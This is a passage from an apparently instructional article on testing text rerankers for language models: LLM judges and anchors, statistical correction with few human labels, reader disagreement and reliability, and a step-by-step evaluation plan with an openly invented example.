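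The choice of comparison text matters too. Some benchmarks save money by comparing every system with one fixed system, called the anchor. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 anchors on 750 prompts and compared the resulting rankings with a human ranking, using Kendall's correlation, which measures how similarly two lists are ordered. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the correlation was 0.58 when the anchor was Qwen3 32B but only 0.32 when it was o3, the strongest of the 22 models. On about 500 prompts, o3 beat every other model, so those comparisons didn't show which of the others was better.

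The study ranks whole systems, but the same problem can arise when testing a reranker. If the judge separately compares the reranker's pick and a random pick with an excellent answer from a stronger model, both will usually lose, and the difference between them will be hard to see. Comparing the two picks directly is better. Don-Yehiya and colleagues likewise advise against anchors when there are at most three systems or a natural baseline.

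### When a model check is informative

An automated check is most reliable when the answer is objectively right or wrong. A program can compare a mathematical result with the known answer, or run software tests that the reranker never used. An LLM judge also does better when it has reference material to check against. On LongJudgeBench's reasoning task, such material raised accuracy by 11 to 30 percentage points for the four judges in the table.

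For prose, a checker from a different model family is preferable to one related to the reranker. But different companies may train their models on similar data, so the checker and the reranker may still make similar errors. The developer should also have readers judge some of the near-equal pairs that the checker will judge. Each pair contains the reranker's pick and a random candidate from the same pool.

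Even on the right pairs, overall agreement can mislead. Suppose a reranker is useless, so that readers prefer its pick exactly half the time. A checker agrees with them on 90% of the pairs where the pick is better but on only 50% of those where it is worse. Its overall agreement is 70%, and it reports a win rate of

$$0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 70\%.$$

A checker that agreed with readers on 70% of the pairs that the reranker's pick wins and 70% of the pairs that it loses would give the correct win rate if the true rate were 50%. If the true rate were 60%, it would give only 54%, because random errors pull the result towards 50%. Developers should therefore measure agreement separately for the two kinds of pair.

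### Correcting many model labels with a few human ones

A biased checker can still be useful if readers label a random sample of the same texts. The developer can use the sample to estimate the checker's average error, then subtract that error from the checker's result for all the texts. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* applies this method, called prediction-powered estimation, to translation metrics.

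Suppose there are $N$ prompts, and readers label a random $n$ of them. If $f_i$ is the model's label for prompt $i$ and $y_i$ the readers' label, the estimate of the readers' average is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in L}(y_i - f_i),$$

where $L$ is the set of prompts that readers labelled. Here each label could be the quality of the reranker's pick minus the quality of a random pick.

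For example, suppose an LLM judge labels 1,000 prompts, and the average gain is 0.060. Readers label a random 100 of these prompts. On those 100, the average gain is 0.058 from the judge's labels and 0.022 from the readers', so the correction is 0.022 − 0.058 = −0.036. The corrected gain is 0.060 − 0.036 = 0.024.

The correction removes the judge's average bias, but whether it also improves on the 100 human labels alone depends on how well the judge tracks readers from prompt to prompt. The squared standard error is

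$$\frac{\sigma_y^2}{N} + \left(\frac{1}{n} - \frac{1}{N}\right)\sigma_{y-f}^2,$$

where $\sigma_y$ is the standard deviation of the readers' labels and $\sigma_{y-f}$ that of the differences. If both sets of labels have a standard deviation of 0.20, the results are:

| Correlation between judge and readers | Standard error | Number of human labels that would be as precise alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 0.024 | 71 |
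| 0.50 | 0.020 | 100 |
| 0.70 | 0.016 | 156 |
| 0.90 | 0.011 | 357 |

With a correlation of 0.90, the 95% confidence interval for the gain is about 0.003 to 0.045, so the reranker probably helps. With the 100 human labels alone, the interval would be −0.017 to 0.061, which includes zero, so we couldn't tell whether the reranker helps. If the correlation is below 0.50, adding the judge makes the estimate less precise.

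The developer can avoid this loss by multiplying the judge's labels by a constant in both parts of the formula. The best constant is the slope of the line that predicts the readers' labels from the judge's, which gives a poor judge little weight. With a correlation of 0.27, the 100 human labels would give an estimate about as precise as 107 human labels would without the judge.

A doubly robust estimate extends the method to cases where some prompts are more likely to get a label than others. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, uses

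$$\hat V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[m_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}(y_i - m_i)\right],$$

where $m_i$ is a predicted label, $\pi_i$ the probability of labelling prompt $i$, and $R_i$ is 1 for a labelled prompt and 0 otherwise. If a prompt has a one in ten chance of getting a label, its correction counts ten times, to represent similar prompts that got none. The estimate remains valid in large samples if either the predictions or the labelling probabilities are right. A developer who chooses the prompts at random knows the probabilities, so bad predictions cost precision but do not bias the result.

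Landesberg tested this on the 5,000-prompt dataset described earlier, estimating recovery from random subsets of the reference labels:

| Share of prompts labelled | Estimated recovery | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.0% | 18.8–23.2% |
| 50% | 20.0% | 17.0–23.0% |
| 25% | 22.2% | 18.1–26.2% |
| 10% | 23.2% | 17.3–29.1% |

A tenth of the labels was enough to show that the judge beat random choice but recovered less than a third of the possible gain. Most of that precision came from the labels, since a tenth of this dataset is still about 500 prompts, and those labels alone would have given an interval of roughly 7 points either way instead of 6. The reference labels also came from GPT-5 rather than readers, so the test shows that the calculation works but not how well a model predicts readers' judgements.

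Choosing which prompts to label by the judge's apparent uncertainty made the estimate less precise. When Landesberg favoured prompts where the judge's top two scores were close, the variance of the estimate was 20% higher than with random labelling when 25% of the prompts were labelled, and twice as high when 50% were. An ideal choice would have cut the variance by 45% and 77% respectively, but it requires knowing in advance how much each prompt's candidates differ in quality.

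## How can text quality be measured when readers disagree?

The usual method is to have several readers rate each text and average their ratings. Averaging removes much of the error from haste or mood. It can't remove a mistake that most readers make, and it can hide a real difference in taste, so the choice of readers matters as much as their number.

Suppose a language model opens a story with "My father died on Tuesday. On Wednesday I returned his library books." One reader rates the passage 5 out of 5 and another rates it 2. There are three possible reasons for the gap:

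- A reader may be inconsistent, and would have given a different rating on another day.
- A reader may lack care or skill. Someone who skims the passage might miss that the father has died.
- The readers may interpret the passage or the standard differently. One finds it restrained, because the errand suggests a grief that the narrator can't express. The other finds it flat, because it describes no feelings.

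### Telling the sources of disagreement apart

Let $y_{ijk}$ be the rating that reader $j$ gives text $i$ on occasion $k$. A simple model is

$$y_{ijk} = Q_i + a_j + c_{ij} + e_{ijk},$$

where $Q_i$ is the average rating the text would get from all possible readers, $a_j$ is the reader's general generosity, $c_{ij}$ is the reader's lasting reaction to this particular text, and $e_{ijk}$ is whatever changes from one occasion to the next.

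Several readers per text and repeat ratings by the same reader give two different correlations. Among candidates for one prompt, they are

$$r_{\text{two readers}} = \frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_Q^2+\sigma_c^2+\sigma_e^2}, \qquad r_{\text{same reader twice}} = \frac{\sigma_Q^2+\sigma_c^2}{\sigma_Q^2+\sigma_c^2+\sigma_e^2}.$$

If two readers' ratings correlate at 0.30 and one reader's repeat ratings correlate at 0.70, then 30% of the variance in ratings comes from shared judgements, 40% from lasting personal reactions and 30% from inconsistency. The repeat ratings should come late enough for readers to have forgotten their earlier ones.

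When a reader consistently disagrees with others about a text, the cause may be lack of skill rather than taste. A reader who never notices irony, for example, will misjudge an ironic text the same way on a second reading. To tell skill from taste, a developer can include texts with a known fault, such as a planted factual error, or ask readers for their reasons. A generous reader doesn't distort the comparison if each reader rates every candidate for a prompt, because the generosity raises all of that reader's scores by the same amount.

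*The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) reports all three sources of disagreement in English teachers' ratings of short stories. Two of the teachers met to reconsider 60 cases on which they had disagreed most. They first rated the cases again without seeing their earlier ratings, and in about 20% of cases one of them contradicted their own earlier rating. Some disagreements arose because a teacher did not know a fact the story relied on. Others were about the standard, such as whether slang that suits a story counts as bad grammar.

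After discussion, the teachers agreed on 80% of the stories, and they differed on the rest because one was stricter than the other. This suggests that much of their initial disagreement was error, but the exercise left out ratings of how enjoyable the stories were, where taste matters most. The teachers may also have agreed out of politeness.

### Agreement and reliability

Fleiss's κ measures how much more often readers agree than chance would predict:

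$$\kappa = \frac{P - P_e}{1 - P_e}.$$

$P$ is the share of reader pairs who give a text the same label, averaged over texts. $P_e$ is the share expected if readers chose labels at random with the same overall frequencies. In the RankGen test, for example, all three readers agreed on 51% of the comparisons and split two to one on the rest. In a two-to-one split, one of the three pairs of readers agrees, so $P$ = 0.51 + 0.49/3 = 0.67. With two equally common labels, $P_e$ is 0.50, so κ is 0.35.

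Reliability is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from differences between the texts. When all readers rate the same texts and the target is the average reader, the reliability of a single rating equals the correlation between two readers' ratings. For choices between two options, κ approximates this reliability well.

Both measures depend on how much the texts differ. When the teachers rated stories by GPT-2, all three gave the same grammar rating to 24.5% of the stories and the same relevance rating to 25.5%. Yet Krippendorff's α, a relative of κ that also suits rating scales, was 0.00 for grammar and 0.54 for relevance. Nearly all the stories were grammatical, so the grammar ratings hardly varied and chance could account for the agreement. α was higher for relevance because the stories differed widely in it.

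Reliability measured on a mixture of good and bad texts will overestimate how reliably readers can rate a reranker's candidates. If quality and rating error both have a standard deviation of 1, reliability is 0.50. If the candidates are more alike and quality has a standard deviation of 0.5, reliability falls to 0.20, even with the same rating error.

In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three Korean readers each gave all four language models a higher average score than the students, by between 9 and 31 points, but they ranked the four models differently. They also agreed less about natural phrasing and creativity than about total scores.

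Readers can agree closely about the quality of prose. In *RAVEL* (2026), 36 people with training in writing scored sets of nine machine-written texts, with two people scoring each text. Their scores had a correlation of 0.87 and a κ of 0.71. Each person scored all nine texts in a set, which makes the scores easier to compare. Agreement might be lower for nine attempts by a single model.

### Noisy labels make a scorer look worse

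If a label is quality plus random error, the error adds to the variance of the labels but not to their covariance with the score. The observed correlation is therefore too low:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R},$$

where $R$ is the reliability of the labels. At a reliability of 0.50, a true correlation of 0.60 appears as 0.42, and even a perfect scorer reaches only 0.71.

More readers per text raise the reliability. If one rating has reliability $R_1$, the average of $k$ readers has

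$$R_k = \frac{kR_1}{1+(k-1)R_1}.$$

For a single-reader reliability of 0.30, this gives:

| Readers per text | Reliability of the average | Observed correlation if the true one is 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.54 |

A developer can estimate the true correlation by dividing the observed one by $\sqrt{R}$, where $R$ is the reliability of the readers' ratings among candidates for the same prompt. When $R$ is low, a small error in estimating it changes the result a lot. The correction also assumes that the readers' errors are unrelated to the scorer's. If both overrate confident writing, that shared bias raises the observed correlation, and dividing by $\sqrt{R}$ magnifies the increase.

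The formula also limits how much of a weak correlation noise can explain. Landesberg's main judge had a within-prompt correlation of only 0.27 with labels from GPT-5, each based on a single rating, while GPT-5.2 reached 0.70 on a smaller sample. If the labels in that sample also came from GPT-5, $\sqrt{R}$ must have been at least about 0.70, because random error in the labels keeps any scorer's correlation from exceeding $\sqrt{R}$. The main judge's correlation with GPT-5's average over many ratings would then be at most about 0.39.

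### Noisy labels make perfect selection look better

To calculate recovery, a developer needs the gain from perfect selection. Using the label of the best-rated candidate overestimates this gain, because the highest rating is partly due to luck. Suppose four texts are equally good and each label has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the four labels will average 1.03 above the texts' true quality, so perfect selection will seem to gain 1.03 when the real gain is zero.

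When the texts do differ, the normal model used earlier gives an apparent maximum gain of $m_N\sigma_Q/\sqrt{R}$ instead of the true $m_N\sigma_Q$. The reranker's measured gain isn't inflated in this way, because the reranker chose without seeing the labels. Its measured recovery is therefore the true recovery multiplied by $\sqrt{R}$. At a reliability of 0.50, a true recovery of 60% appears as 42%.

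The remedy is to divide each text's readers at random into two halves, choose the best candidate using one half's average ratings, and score that candidate with the other half's. Suppose four equally good texts get these averages:

| Text | First half of the readers | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.6 | 5.3 |
| B | 5.9 | 4.8 |
| C | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| D | 4.4 | 4.4 |

Both columns average 5.0. The first half of the readers rates B highest, and B seems to gain 0.9 by their ratings but loses 0.2 by the other half's. The second half rates C highest, and C seems to gain 0.5 by their ratings but gains only 0.1 by the first half's. Choosing and scoring with the same readers gives an average gain of 0.70, while scoring each half's choice with the other half's ratings gives −0.05, close to the correct answer of zero. The translation researchers did the same in 2004 when they chose with one reference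 translation and graded with the other three.

Splitting the readers removes the upward bias, but it measures what half the readers could achieve by choosing, which is less than perfect selection. If quality has a standard deviation of 1 and so does the error in each half's average, the results for four candidates are:

| Method | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| Choose and score with the same half | 1.46 |
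| Choose with one half, score with the other | 0.73 |
| True gain from perfect selection | 1.03 |

In the normal model, the true gain is the geometric mean of the two estimates, the square root of their product. With real ratings, reporting both estimates as a range is safer. Neither calculation removes a bias shared by both halves.

### Crowd workers and experts

Researchers often hire readers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Karpinska and colleagues had its workers and English teachers rate 200 human-written stories and 200 stories by GPT-2 from 1 to 5. The workers' task for human stories ran on three separate days with different people:

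| Readers | Coherence, human | Coherence, GPT-2 | Relevance, human | Relevance, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, one kind of story | 3.92–4.11 | 3.82 | 3.46–3.71 | 3.44 |
| Workers, both kinds side by side | 3.83 | 3.39 | 3.49 | 2.70 |
| Teachers, one kind at a time | 4.38 | 3.73 | 3.82 | 2.54 |

Workers who saw only GPT-2's stories rated them almost as highly as other workers rated the human ones. The difference became clear when workers saw both together. A test of a reranker should likewise show readers the candidates for a prompt together.

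Even when workers read texts side by side, their individual ratings remained unreliable, with α at most 0.20. That is enough agreement to compare averages over 200 stories, but a reranker's labels have to distinguish individual texts.

Carelessness was part of the problem, since about 42% of the ratings came from workers who typically spent less than 40 seconds on a task. The teachers cost only somewhat more, at $187.50 per 200 stories compared with $144. They said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a standard. But they too had an α of about zero for how enjoyable the stories were, so expertise did not produce agreement on everything.

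Untrained readers also tend to judge a text by its surface. Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, asked 780 workers whether people or machines had written stories, news articles and recipes. The workers were right 58% of the time with GPT-2 and 50%, no better than guessing, with GPT-3. In a sample of the reasons they gave, nearly half concerned form, such as spelling or style, and a quarter concerned content. Some workers took a feature as a sign of a human writer while others took the same feature as a sign of a machine. Brief training raised accuracy on GPT-3 to 55% at best. Spotting machine-written text is a different task from judging quality, but a reader who attends mainly to spelling will see little difference between a current model's candidate texts.

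Readers can also agree on a mistake. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, told language models to answer either cautiously or authoritatively, then compared crowd workers' error reports with their own careful checks of 300 answers. Workers missed more factual errors when the answer sounded assertive. Quality ratings correlated with perceived assertiveness (0.68), though better answers may also sound more assured.

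Inattention probably doesn't explain this result. In an earlier part of the study, workers rated an answer to the wrong prompt below its competitor more than 97% of the time. Hiring more such readers would not remove the bias, because their errors tend to go in the same direction. Reward models also give lower scores to answers that express doubt, so crowd labels could make a reranker's choice of a confident but wrong answer look correct.

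Experts and general readers may want different things from literary writing. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared 28 readers trained in Master of Fine Arts (MFA) writing programmes with 516 college-educated general readers. When the AI text came from models given only instructions and examples, the MFA readers preferred human writing roughly eightfold on quality. The general readers chose the AI text in 50–62% of comparisons, depending on the model.

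Agreement on quality was also much higher among the MFA readers, with a κ of 0.41 compared with 0.08 for the general readers. If we treat κ as the reliability of one vote, it takes two MFA readers or 12 general readers to reach a reliability of 0.50. Using 12 general readers instead of one would give a better estimate of what general readers like, but not of what the MFA readers like.

The gap between groups can be smaller in other tasks. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) studied emotional-support replies and found that lay readers hardly agreed with one another on three qualities, with coefficients of 0.08 to 0.27. But the lay average agreed with the expert average, with coefficients of 0.41 to 0.53. The two comparisons used different coefficients, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but averaging evidently revealed a judgement that the two groups partly shared.

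*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) looked for the text features that explain such differences, using 1,471 stories and 101 readers from five datasets. The readers fell into two groups. One, mainly non-experts, cared most about readability and rich wording. The other, mainly experts, valued how themes developed, how varied the rhetoric was and how emotion changed through the story. *Can Artificial Intelligence Write Like Borges?* (2025) describes a similar split over very short Spanish stories, where enthusiasts responded more to entertainment and emotional impact than to form.

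A scorer can predict the preferences of one group of readers but not another. In *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025), an LLM judge's ratings of novelty predicted both expert and crowd preferences, but its ratings of pragmaticality, roughly whether an expression works in its context, predicted only the crowd's. The judge was weak at rating pragmaticality, so the result does not show that experts ignore this quality.

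### Is disagreement error or information?

One view is that each text has a single true level of quality, which readers measure with error. The ratings of 5 and 2 for the passage about the library books are then both imperfect measurements, and the average of enough ratings would give the true level. Ordinary reward-model training fits this view when developers reduce several people's choices to one majority label.

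Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues that much disagreement is information. Labels may vary because the text is ambiguous, because readers have different backgrounds, or because several answers are reasonable. On this view, the two readers may both have noticed that the narrator mentions no feelings, but valued that differently. An average of 3.5 would describe neither reader's opinion. Plank considers how to separate readers' errors from real variation an open problem.

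The same measurements can give different reliabilities under the two views. In the earlier example, 30% of the variance was shared, 40% was personal and 30% was inconsistency. If the aim is to know the text's one true quality, the personal part is noise and a single rating has a reliability of 0.30. The reliability rises to 0.70 if the aim is to know what a particular reader likes, because the personal part then counts as signal, at least where it reflects taste.

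The choice also affects how much a reranker can achieve. In the normal model, a perfect reranker for the average reader, which picks the same text for everyone, would give an individual reader $\sqrt{0.30/0.70}$, or 65%, of the gain from a perfect reranker for that individual.

Evidence that disagreement is more than noise comes from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*. They studied two sets of answer pairs, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several people had compared or rated each pair. After setting aside slight differences, they found that people preferred opposite answers in 39% and 24% of pairs. The researchers then examined samples of these pairs and listed the likely causes, often more than one per pair:

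| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

They conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences, not labelling mistakes. But they inferred the causes from the texts of the answers, so the table is good evidence of what people could reasonably disagree about but weaker evidence of why they did. For example, two answers may differ in length, but a reader may still have chosen between them carelessly. Only repeat ratings would show how often that happened.

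Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models gave similar score gaps to pairs people disagreed on and pairs they agreed on. A large gap between a reranker's top two candidates is therefore not evidence that most readers would prefer the winner. They also trained reward models to predict a distribution of scores, and these were better at telling disputed pairs from agreed ones, raising the area under the ROC curve by 0.16.

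The way a question is asked can create disagreement too. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, study cases where a reader considers more than one rating reasonable but must choose one. Suppose the question is whether a passage is moving, and readers and two LLM judges hold these views:

| Who answers | Only yes is reasonable | Only no is reasonable | Either is reasonable | Yes when forced to choose |
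|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | 40% | 20% | 40% | 50% |
| Judge A | 40% | 20% | 40% | 70% |
| Judge B | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% |

Judge A rates exactly the same answers as reasonable as the readers do, but when both yes and no are reasonable, it usually answers yes and the readers usually answer no. A developer who collects only forced choices would therefore pick judge B, even though it never rates both answers as reasonable.

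In tests with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models, judges chosen using forced-choice ratings performed, in the worst case, 31% worse than judges chosen by asking raters for every reasonable rating. An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), treats the effect of forced choice as a separate source of variation, alongside interpretation and lapses of attention. The tests did not cover reranking, where the equivalent would be to let readers mark every candidate they could reasonably call the best.

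### Choosing whose judgement to predict

A developer has to decide what the labels should represent before calling any candidate the best. Suppose six general readers and four fiction editors rate three openings for a story. A is openly emotional, B is competent and inoffensive, and C is the passage about the library books:

| Opening | Each general reader | Each editor | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
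| A | 4 | 1 | 2.8 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |
| C | 1 | 5 | 2.6 |

A is best by majority vote, B is best by average rating, and the editors rate C highest. Adding more readers from the same two groups in the same proportions would not settle which text is best, because every rating in the table may already be perfectly reliable.

If we assume that a text has one true quality, it is natural to average readers' ratings, or to take a majority vote when readers only choose between texts. A majority vote doesn't show how strongly the minority dislikes the winner. An average reflects strength of opinion, but it relies on the step from 1 to 2 meaning as much as the step from 4 to 5, and on different readers using the scale in the same way. It can also favour texts that no reader loves.

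If disagreement among readers is informative, a text's label can be the whole distribution of its ratings. The developer still needs a rule for choosing between texts, such as picking the one that the fewest readers rate below 3. Estimating a distribution also takes many readers. If 40% of an audience dislikes a text, an estimate of that share from ten readers will typically be off by about 15 percentage points.

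Naming the audience is often simpler, since a magazine's reranker only needs to pick text that its editors or subscribers like. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) takes its labels from decisions that communities made for their own purposes, such as votes, acceptances and prizes. These decisions come from the intended audience and had real consequences, but they can also depend on things outside the text, as when a television show drops an item for lack of time.

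Audiences also differ by culture. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, tested scorers on ten cultures, each represented by one language. Each scorer had to pick the culturally appropriate answer from four options. The best scorer, the language model Qwen3-235B, averaged 76.5% accuracy, ranging from 69.9% in Arabic to 83.4% in German. Of the ten leading scorers, the most accurate in English (77.5%) was the least accurate in Vietnamese (64.3%). A scorer that does well with English-speaking readers may therefore be a poor choice for other readers.

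Questions about values were the hardest. The researchers found that most reward models relied more on surface features, such as an explicit mention of the culture, than on the relevant cultural ideas. The benchmark tests cultural knowledge and appropriateness, not taste in prose, and it assumes one best answer per culture. Many of its questions about values come from the World Values Survey, which records how opinions differ within and between countries.

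The narrowest approach is to measure quality for a single user, as in Personalized RewardBench. Other people's ratings then help only as far as their tastes resemble the user's, and averaging over readers no longer removes error. The developer has to rely on the user's own choices, including repeated ones, which show how consistent the user's judgements are.

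## How should a reranker be tested before it is relied on?

A useful test tries the reranker with the generator, prompts and readers it will be used with, and compares its picks with those of simpler methods. The seven steps below begin with small checks that can end the test early, so that only a promising reranker goes on to the full comparison, which takes more work.

All the steps use the same invented example, with invented results. An online writing service uses a language model to write story openings of about 120 words. A learned reranker picks one of eight openings for each prompt, and the service wants to know whether to use the reranker.

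### 1. Name the readers, the quality and the smallest useful gain

The service chooses readers from among its subscribers, most of whom write fiction as a hobby. It asks them only which opening makes them want to read on. The winner might be different if the readers were professional editors or the question were about originality.

Krishna and colleagues found that scoring took 1–10% as long as generating the texts, so almost all the extra computation in reranking goes into generating more candidates. Producing eight openings takes the service nearly eight times as much computation as producing one. The service decides that this is worthwhile if readers prefer the reranker's pick to another opening from the same pool in at least 60% of decided comparisons, meaning those in which the reader has a preference. If readers have no preference 15% of the time, a 60% win rate means that they favour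 the pick in 51% of all comparisons and the other opening in 34%.

The service writes down this minimum before it sees any results, because afterwards it would be easy to justify accepting a smaller gain.

### 2. Draw fresh prompts and candidates

The developer takes 340 prompts at random from last month's requests, with at most one per customer and none that the reranker saw in training. A test set of 240 prompts goes unused until the final comparison. The other 100 are development prompts, for trying things out. The generator writes eight openings for every prompt, using the instructions and sampling settings that the service will use.

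A random sample keeps the natural mix of prompts. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, proves that when preferences are spread over many kinds of prompt, no way of distributing the comparisons does substantially better than following the natural mix, including concentrating them on the kinds of prompt where readers' preferences are strongest.

Lee also argues that a curated set of prompts makes differences between models easier to detect. The evidence for this is mixed. For the same pairs of models, results varied about 1.5 times as much from prompt to prompt in Chatbot Arena as in MT-Bench, a small curated benchmark. But the typical winning margin was no larger in MT-Bench, where the median win rate was 78.5%, compared with 82.1% in Chatbot Arena. A reranker that does well on curated prompts also may not do well on the requests customers send.

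### 3. Check that readers can tell the candidates apart

A reranker can please readers as a group only if they agree to some extent on which openings are better. To test for agreement, four subscribers rate all eight openings for each of 40 development prompts on a scale from 1 to 7. The developer uses two readers' ratings to choose the best opening in each pool and the other two readers' ratings to score it, so that a rating that is high by chance can't both select an opening and raise its score.

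The chosen openings score 0.4 points above their pool's average (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 0.6). The readers evidently share some preferences, so the test continues.

A result close to zero with a narrow interval would have ended work on the reranker. The openings might have been equally good, in which case the developer could have tried sampling settings that give more varied text. Or the readers might have had strong but conflicting tastes, and the service would have needed to choose a narrower audience. A wide interval around zero would only have meant that 40 prompts were too few.

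### 4. Build a labelled pool and replay scorers on it

The four readers now rate the openings for the remaining 60 development prompts, which gives 800 openings with four ratings each. The developer can run any scorer on these openings and look up how readers rated its picks, without asking the readers again.

Two recent studies used this design. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) had the language model o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems, then compared several ways of choosing among the same 464 proofs and calculated the score of the best possible choice. With only 29 problems, small differences between the methods could easily be due to chance. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) generated eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts not used in training, and reused them for every method. Two reward models judged the picks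 instead of people, so the study's procedure is a better example to follow than its source of labels.

The second study also used each pool's average score as the random baseline, which avoids the noise of actually drawing a text. For the 100 invented pools, the replay gives:

| Method of choosing | Average rating | Gain over a random draw |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 4.10 | – |
| Longest opening | 4.18 | 0.08 |
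| Most probable opening | 4.02 | −0.08 |
| Consensus choice | 4.13 | 0.03 |
| Learned reranker | 4.40 | 0.30 |

The 95% interval for the reranker's gain is 0.17 to 0.43. Its lead over the longest opening is 0.22 points, with an interval of 0.04 to 0.40.

Even a within-prompt correlation cannot replace calculating the gain itself. In one of Landesberg's tests, GPT-4.1-nano had a slightly higher within-prompt correlation than the main judge but recovered only 2% of the possible gain, compared with the main judge's 21%.

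### What each baseline rules out

The reranker's pick is compared with a random draw from the same pool, so both texts have the same generator, prompt and settings. If the pick does better, the reranker's choice must be the reason. Comparing the pick with last year's output, or with text from different instructions, would mix the effect of the choice with the effect of a different generator or prompt.

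The longest opening tests whether the reranker does more than count words.

The most probable opening is the one with the highest average log-probability per token according to the generator. Choosing it requires only access to the generator's probabilities, and tests whether the generator already has the information that the reranker adds. This method works much better for some tasks than others. On the programming benchmark HumanEval, Jain and colleagues found that it achieved 53.9% accuracy, compared with 43.5% for a random choice. In the RankGen study, choosing the most probable continuation made the results much worse, because such text tends to be dull and repetitive.

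The consensus choice is the text most like the others in its pool. In the simplest version that Jain and colleagues tested, the score of candidate $i$ is

$$\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} |W_i \cap W_j|,$$

where $W_i$ is the set of different words in that candidate. (They also divide by the size of the vocabulary, which does not affect the choice.) An opening that shares 40 different words with each of the others therefore beats one that shares 30. If the reranker does no better than this, it may only be avoiding odd candidates.

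The consensus choice also reached 53.9% on HumanEval with the generator Codex-002. Gains elsewhere were smaller. On news summaries, the consensus choice raised ROUGE-2, which counts word pairs shared with a reference summary, from 19.7 to 21.0. In a few tests it did slightly worse than a random choice. Jain and colleagues deliberately did not correct for length, to avoid favouring repetitive text, so longer candidates have an advantage. They did not test stories, where the opening most like the others may also be the least original.

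The last baseline is a better generator or prompt at equal cost. The money for eight openings might instead buy one opening from a larger model, or time to improve the prompt. When Chakrabarty and colleagues used writing prompts of about 30 words, the median scores for all the models were between 4.8 and 6.6 out of 10. When they lengthened the prompts to about 180 words by adding details of the content, the median score of the newest models rose to around 7. These scores came from their own trained scorer, not from readers, but the gain is large enough that a developer should try improving the prompt before paying for eight candidates.

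This baseline can't come from the labelled pool, because it needs new text. It belongs in the blind comparison.

### 5. Run a blind comparison in random order

For each of the 240 test prompts, one subscriber ranks the reranker's pick, another opening from the same pool of eight, and a single opening by a larger model that costs about as much as all eight together. The three openings appear in random order with the same layout, and the subscriber does not know where any of them came from. Subscribers may say they have no preference between two openings.

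For each prompt, the developer draws an opening at random from the seven the reranker did not pick, and the reader compares it with the reranker's pick. If the developer drew from all eight, the reader would be comparing an opening with itself on about one prompt in eight, or 30 of the 240.

This makes the reranker look slightly better, since the random draw can never be the pick. The average difference in quality is 8/7 of the difference from a draw that includes all eight, so multiplying it by 7/8 gives the true gain. For win rates, the developer can count each coincidence as half a win. A win rate of 60% against the other seven is then equivalent to

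$$\tfrac{7}{8}(60\%) + \tfrac{1}{8}(50\%) = 58.75\%$$

against a draw from the whole pool.

### How many comparisons are enough?

The number depends on the smallest win rate that the developer wants to detect. Suppose the developer will call a result significant if it would arise less than 5% of the time when readers have no overall preference (a two-sided 5% level). If the true win rate is $p$, the number of decided comparisons needed for an 80% chance of a significant result is approximately

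$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p-0.5}\right)^2.$$

The 80% is the power of the test. For 90% power, 1.28 replaces 0.84.

| True win rate | Comparisons for 80% power | Comparisons for 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 783 | 1,047 |
| 60% | 194 | 259 |
| 65% | 85 | 113 |
| 70% | 47 | 62 |

Halving the distance between 50% and the win rate to be detected roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed. To detect its minimum win rate of 60%, the service needs 194 comparisons in which readers have a preference. If readers have no preference in 15% of cases, the test needs 229 prompts, so 240 leaves a small margin.

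Many published tests have been too small to detect gains of this size. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) found that most human evaluations from a leading language-processing conference in 2019 had a sample size of 100 or less. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) cites a survey in which the median evaluation used 100 texts and only 23% of papers reported a statistical analysis. With 100 decided comparisons, a reranker with a true win rate of 60% has only about a 50% chance of a significant result, and one with a true win rate of 55% has less than a 20% chance. A non-significant result from such a small test is therefore poor evidence that a reranker is useless. Lee makes the same point about comparisons between models.

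Lee suggests running a pilot of 30 to 100 decided comparisons and calculating the sample size from its result. In Lee's example, a pilot of 50 comparisons gives a win rate of 56%, so the full test would need about 731 comparisons for 90% power. But the pilot's 95% interval runs from 42% to 70%. If the true win rate were 70%, about 60 comparisons would be enough, while at 50% there would be no gain to detect. It is safer to base the sample size on the smallest useful gain, although a small pilot can show that a gain is very large.

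### Why several readers of one pair do not count separately

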